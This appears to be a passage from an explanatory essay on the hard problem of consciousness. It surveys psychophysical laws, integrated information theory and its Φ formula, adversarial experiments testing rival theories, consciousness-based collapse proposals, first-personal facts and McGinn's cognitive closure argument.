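If feelings do not follow from the physical truths, we can add what philosophers call psychophysical laws, which specify when feelings occur. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, report that Chalmers compares this step to the acceptance of electromagnetic fields, which added to the basic properties recognized in Newton's mechanics. Critics have called these laws "nomological danglers" because they would hang off the system of physical laws. The laws of physics are few and concern simple things, but a law about pain would seem to attach one feeling to an arrangement of billions of cells.

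Chalmers has therefore looked for general principles that would cover many feelings at once. He proposed three in 1995. One is the suggestion that information has both a physical and a felt aspect. According to the principle of structural coherence, the structure of a person's experience matches the structure of the information their brain makes available for speech and action. For example, if red looks more like orange than like blue, the brain must be able to use that similarity. According to the principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same detailed pattern of causes and effects have the same feelings, whatever they are made of. If the D-valves in Levine's aliens affect one another exactly as our neurons do, the aliens would feel pain exactly as we do.

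Chalmers supports organisational invariance with a thought experiment. Suppose that a silicon copy of part of the cook's brain would produce an experience of blue where the neurons produce red. An engineer installs the copy as a backup and switches back and forth between it and the neurons, so the tomato looks red to the cook, then blue, then red again. But the copy does exactly what the neurons did, so the cook never says or thinks that anything has changed. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe. His opponents can reply that the set-up guarantees the cook's failure to notice, since the engineer built the copy to leave everything the cook says and thinks unchanged.

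Tononi's integrated information theory goes further, because it includes a formula. In 2008 he and David Balduzzi published a version that measures how much the present state of a whole system tells us about its previous state, beyond what its parts tell us separately:

Φ = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over the possible previous states s. p(s) is the probability of s given the present state of the whole system, and q(s) is its probability if we cut the system into parts and consider each part alone, replacing signals from the other parts with random ones. The theory uses the cut that loses the least information after adjusting for the sizes of the parts.

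Two switches each copy the other at every step. If the left one is now on and the right one off, then a moment ago the left one was off and the right one on. The whole system gives that earlier state a probability of 1. The current state of either switch alone gives no information about its own past, because it copied its neighbour. Considered separately, the switches make all four previous states equally likely, so Φ = log₂ (1 / ¼) = 2 bits. If each switch instead keeps its own state, the whole and the parts both give one previous state a probability of 1, so Φ = log₂ 1 = 0. On Tononi's theory, the first pair has a tiny amount of experience and the second has none. Later versions of the theory use a more complicated measure.

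Such a law would be as definite as any in physics, but it would not explain why feelings exist. Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being unified, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He therefore assumes that experiences exist. Someone could accept the formula and still wonder why integration feels like anything, to which the theory's answer is that experience is integration.

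In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the formula could also give some simple networks of logic gates, which do nothing intelligent, a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of gates would be conscious. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, uses a power grid as the example and asks how anyone would check whether it was conscious. Love points out that even with people, no biological measurement can prove or disprove that someone is in pain. Researchers treat what the person says as the best evidence, and a power grid can't give that kind of report.

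Love concludes that no science of feeling is possible, and proposes testing claims about consciousness by replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" and seeing whether the result is absurd. But this test rules out too much, because "The Meaning of Life disappears under anaesthesia" is absurd, yet Love regards the study of how anaesthetics abolish experience as good science.

Love's doubt about checking the laws is much stronger, because rival laws can make the same predictions about everything people report. For example, Chalmers's principle implies that an exact computer simulation of the cook's brain would feel the burn, and Tononi's theory implies that it need not, but the simulation would say "that hurts" either way. Physicists often test a law on things they can observe and then apply it to things they cannot, such as the centre of the Sun. Psychologists could likewise test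 a psychophysical law on people and then apply it to power grids, but the tests might not show which of the rival laws is correct.

### What happened when two theories met

Laboratories have nevertheless begun to test such theories against each other. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol*, set out a plan to compare Tononi's theory with global neuronal workspace theory. The workspace theory, of which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is a leading proponent, says that people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. The plan is "adversarial" because supporters of both theories helped to design the experiments and agreed beforehand on which results would count against their theory.

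The theories predict activity in different places and at different times. Suppose someone looks at a face for a second and a half. The workspace theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the face appears and another when it vanishes, because the content of experience changes at those moments. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the cortex will keep working in synchrony for as long as the experience lasts.

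Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results from 256 participants, who saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or a second and a half. The researchers used brain scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes inside the skulls of patients who already had them for medical reasons. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* explains that each method had its own group of participants, so the data sets are independent.

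Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory implies, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony there. The prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but the predicted second burst was mostly missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that weak instruments cannot explain the missing burst, since the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly to the same pictures moments earlier.

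The team did not name a winner. They followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that one failed prediction rarely refutes a theory, because its defenders can revise a secondary assumption. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that some rival theories also predict prefrontal activity, so even a successful prediction would not have singled out the workspace theory. Supporters of that theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

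The experiment compared correlates of feeling, the brain activity that accompanies it. Participants could see every picture clearly, so the researchers assumed that seeing the pictures felt like something and looked for activity that matched what people saw and for how long. Zombies, which are physically identical to people but feel nothing, would have produced the same recordings. If one theory had passed every test, we would know more about which activity goes with seeing a face, but not about why that activity feels like anything.

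No one calculated Φ for a participant, either. A system with n parts can be cut in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. For the 302 neurons of a roundworm, that is about 4 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The prediction about the back of the cortex depends on further assumptions about where Φ is likely to be high, so its failure would not show that the formula is wrong. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Researchers can place electrodes more freely in these animals than in people, but the animals cannot describe what they see.

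### Laws that change how matter moves

Kent says we cannot claim a complete account of physics without including consciousness, since all evidence for our physical theories comes through it. This shows that a complete account must include consciousness, but not that consciousness must be basic. All our evidence about distant galaxies comes through telescopes, for example, but telescopes are not basic. Kent's better reason is James's argument that feelings suit our needs too well to have no effects. If feelings do have effects, and are not brain processes, then we must revise the laws of motion.

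Chalmers describes how this could work with a law that a conscious state can never be in a superposition. A quantum system in a superposition has no single definite state.

1. An electron is in a superposition of two positions, left and right.
2. The cook looks at a detector. Under the ordinary quantum equation, the cook's brain joins the superposition, so that one part of it registers "left" and the other "right".
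3. The cook would then have two experiences in superposition, which the new law forbids.
4. Nature therefore selects one experience at random, and with it a definite brain state and a definite position for the electron.

Theories in which superpositions really collapse predict slightly different results from theories in which they never do, but the differences are too small for present instruments to detect. To make the proposal exact, Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen have explored using Φ as the measure of consciousness. A quantum computer with a high enough Φ should then depart from the standard predictions, and Kent lists a search for such anomalies among the tests worth doing. Another is to have widely separated people directly observe the results of a Bell experiment, which measures correlations between distant particles.

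These tests would not rely on anyone's reports, so they partly answer Love. Kent gives a probability of 0.2 to new laws connected with consciousness in any way, and 0.15 to new laws that would allow an effective "consciousness meter". But a successful test would show only that systems with a high Φ collapse superpositions. To treat the instrument as a consciousness meter, we would need to assume that whatever causes the collapse is a feeling.

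Kent also studies laws that apply to whole histories instead of single moments. Suppose ten balls start equally divided between two urns, and at each of 20 steps someone moves a randomly chosen ball to the other urn. Each urn will usually hold about five balls. A path-guided law might instead make a sequence more probable the closer it stays to a steady decline from five balls to none in the first urn. An observer who saw that decline would have good reason to believe in the law. Kent mentions, as a much more speculative idea, that the emergence of consciousness might need an explanation of this kind. Such a law could explain why the universe came to contain brains, which might otherwise have been very unlikely, but we would still need to know why brains feel anything.

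### Facts that hold only from a point of view

DeBrota and List think that adding properties or laws may not be enough, because the result would still describe the world from no particular point of view. They consider adding facts that are irreducibly first-personal. When List looks at a beige computer screen, he could express one such fact by saying "I am seeing a beige screen". DeBrota and List argue that this fact differs from the fact that Christian List is seeing a beige screen, because the first holds only from List's perspective and the second holds for everyone. The usual view is that the two sentences express the same fact.

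The claim that there are first-personal facts is stronger than the one Chalmers and Jackson make with their "you are here" marker, which shows a reader her place on a map that is the same for everybody. If there are first-personal facts, there may be no single map. "I feel a burn" is true from the cook's point of view, and "I feel no burn" is true from the waiter's. A world that contained both facts without tying each to a point of view would contradict itself.

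DeBrota and List say that the ordinary scientific view combines three assumptions, and that each way out of the contradiction gives up one of them. Relationalists say that facts hold relative to a subject, not absolutely. Fragmentalists deny that reality fits together into one coherent whole, so both facts can be real without being real together. Those who believe in many subjective worlds say that the cook and the waiter each have their own. DeBrota and List find a similar conflict in quantum mechanics, where some interpretations make the result of a measurement depend on the observer. They stress that this is a parallel and do not claim that one puzzle solves the other.

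Love denies that such interpretations help with feeling. Physicists who accept them still have rules, the same for everyone, for converting between perspectives. In the simplest case, if a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30, someone on the platform measures the passenger's speed as 31. But nobody has a rule for getting from a description of the cook's nerves to what the cook feels.

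First-personal facts would explain why Mary's books left something out, since books contain only what holds for every reader, but they would not explain why any feelings exist. DeBrota and List define the view as the claim that reality includes some first-personal facts for each conscious subject, so the definition takes conscious subjects for granted. We could still ask why there are facts from the cook's point of view and none from the stove's.

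### How the additions compare

| What is added | Would it explain why any feelings exist? | What it leaves brute | How it could be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered physical properties | Yes, if feelings follow from them | The properties themselves | Not until someone describes one |
| Psychophysical laws | Only by assuming that certain systems have them | The laws | By people's reports, which cannot decide between some rival laws |
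| Laws by which consciousness changes how matter moves | No, but they would say what feelings do | Why the thing that moves matter is felt | By looking for departures from quantum theory |
| First-personal facts | No, they assume conscious subjects | Why some things are subjects | No known experiment |

Undiscovered physical properties are the only addition in the table that could explain feelings in terms of something that is not a feeling. They are also the only one that nobody can describe, and the English philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there is a reason for that.

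### A missing piece beyond our reach

McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that the brain must have some natural property, P, that accounts for consciousness. He sees three alternatives and finds none believable: denying that we are conscious, accepting a miracle, or treating the connection between brains and feelings as a brute fact. A theory that described P would make pain no more mysterious than the liver's production of bile, but he thinks humans can never understand that theory. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form a concept of that property. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist.

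McGinn considers two ways we might reach P. One is to attend to our own feelings. The cook learns from this what the burn is like, but not how it depends on the brain. The other is to study the brain. Our senses show us things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could let us understand why a brain feels. Scientists go beyond what they can see, but he says they do so by extending it, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. They also introduce a new property only when they need it to explain their observations. Everything we observe in a brain has a physical explanation that does not mention feelings, so explaining those observations will never require P.

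He also argues that a general theory of how brains produce feelings would let us understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. That would require grasping what the experience is like, which he thinks we cannot do. He concludes that a fully general theory is beyond us, whatever we learn about our own case.

The bat argument shows at most that we cannot understand every part of the complete theory. We might still be able to explain why there is any feeling at all, since that may not require knowing what each feeling is like. The argument about the two routes also has a gap. McGinn shows that introspection alone will not lead us to P, and argues that observing the brain alone will not either. But scientists can use both at once, as pain researchers do when they compare people's pain ratings with their nerve activity. Trying to explain why the ratings and nerve activity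 go together could lead someone to propose a property that neither would suggest alone.

People who accept basic psychophysical laws also deny that P has to exist. McGinn calls a brute connection between brains and feelings implausible, but he doesn't show that it is impossible. Chalmers thinks McGinn's position is ultimately a form of Russellian monism, with P as the hidden nature of matter.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that McGinn confuses what we cannot find intuitive with what we cannot know. Nobody can picture a curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists understand it well enough to calculate the orbit of Mercury. This is a good reason not to give up on explaining feelings. McGinn could answer that in physics a successful calculation may be all we want, but a formula that correctly predicted every pain might still leave us wondering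 why anything hurts.

McGinn still holds his view, and in *Mysterian News* (2026) he predicts that it will become orthodox in twenty to fifty years. When a reader suggested that artificial intelligence might solve the problem, he replied that he would not rule it out, because an AI lacks the biases of creatures that depend on their senses. He added that we might be unable to understand its solution.
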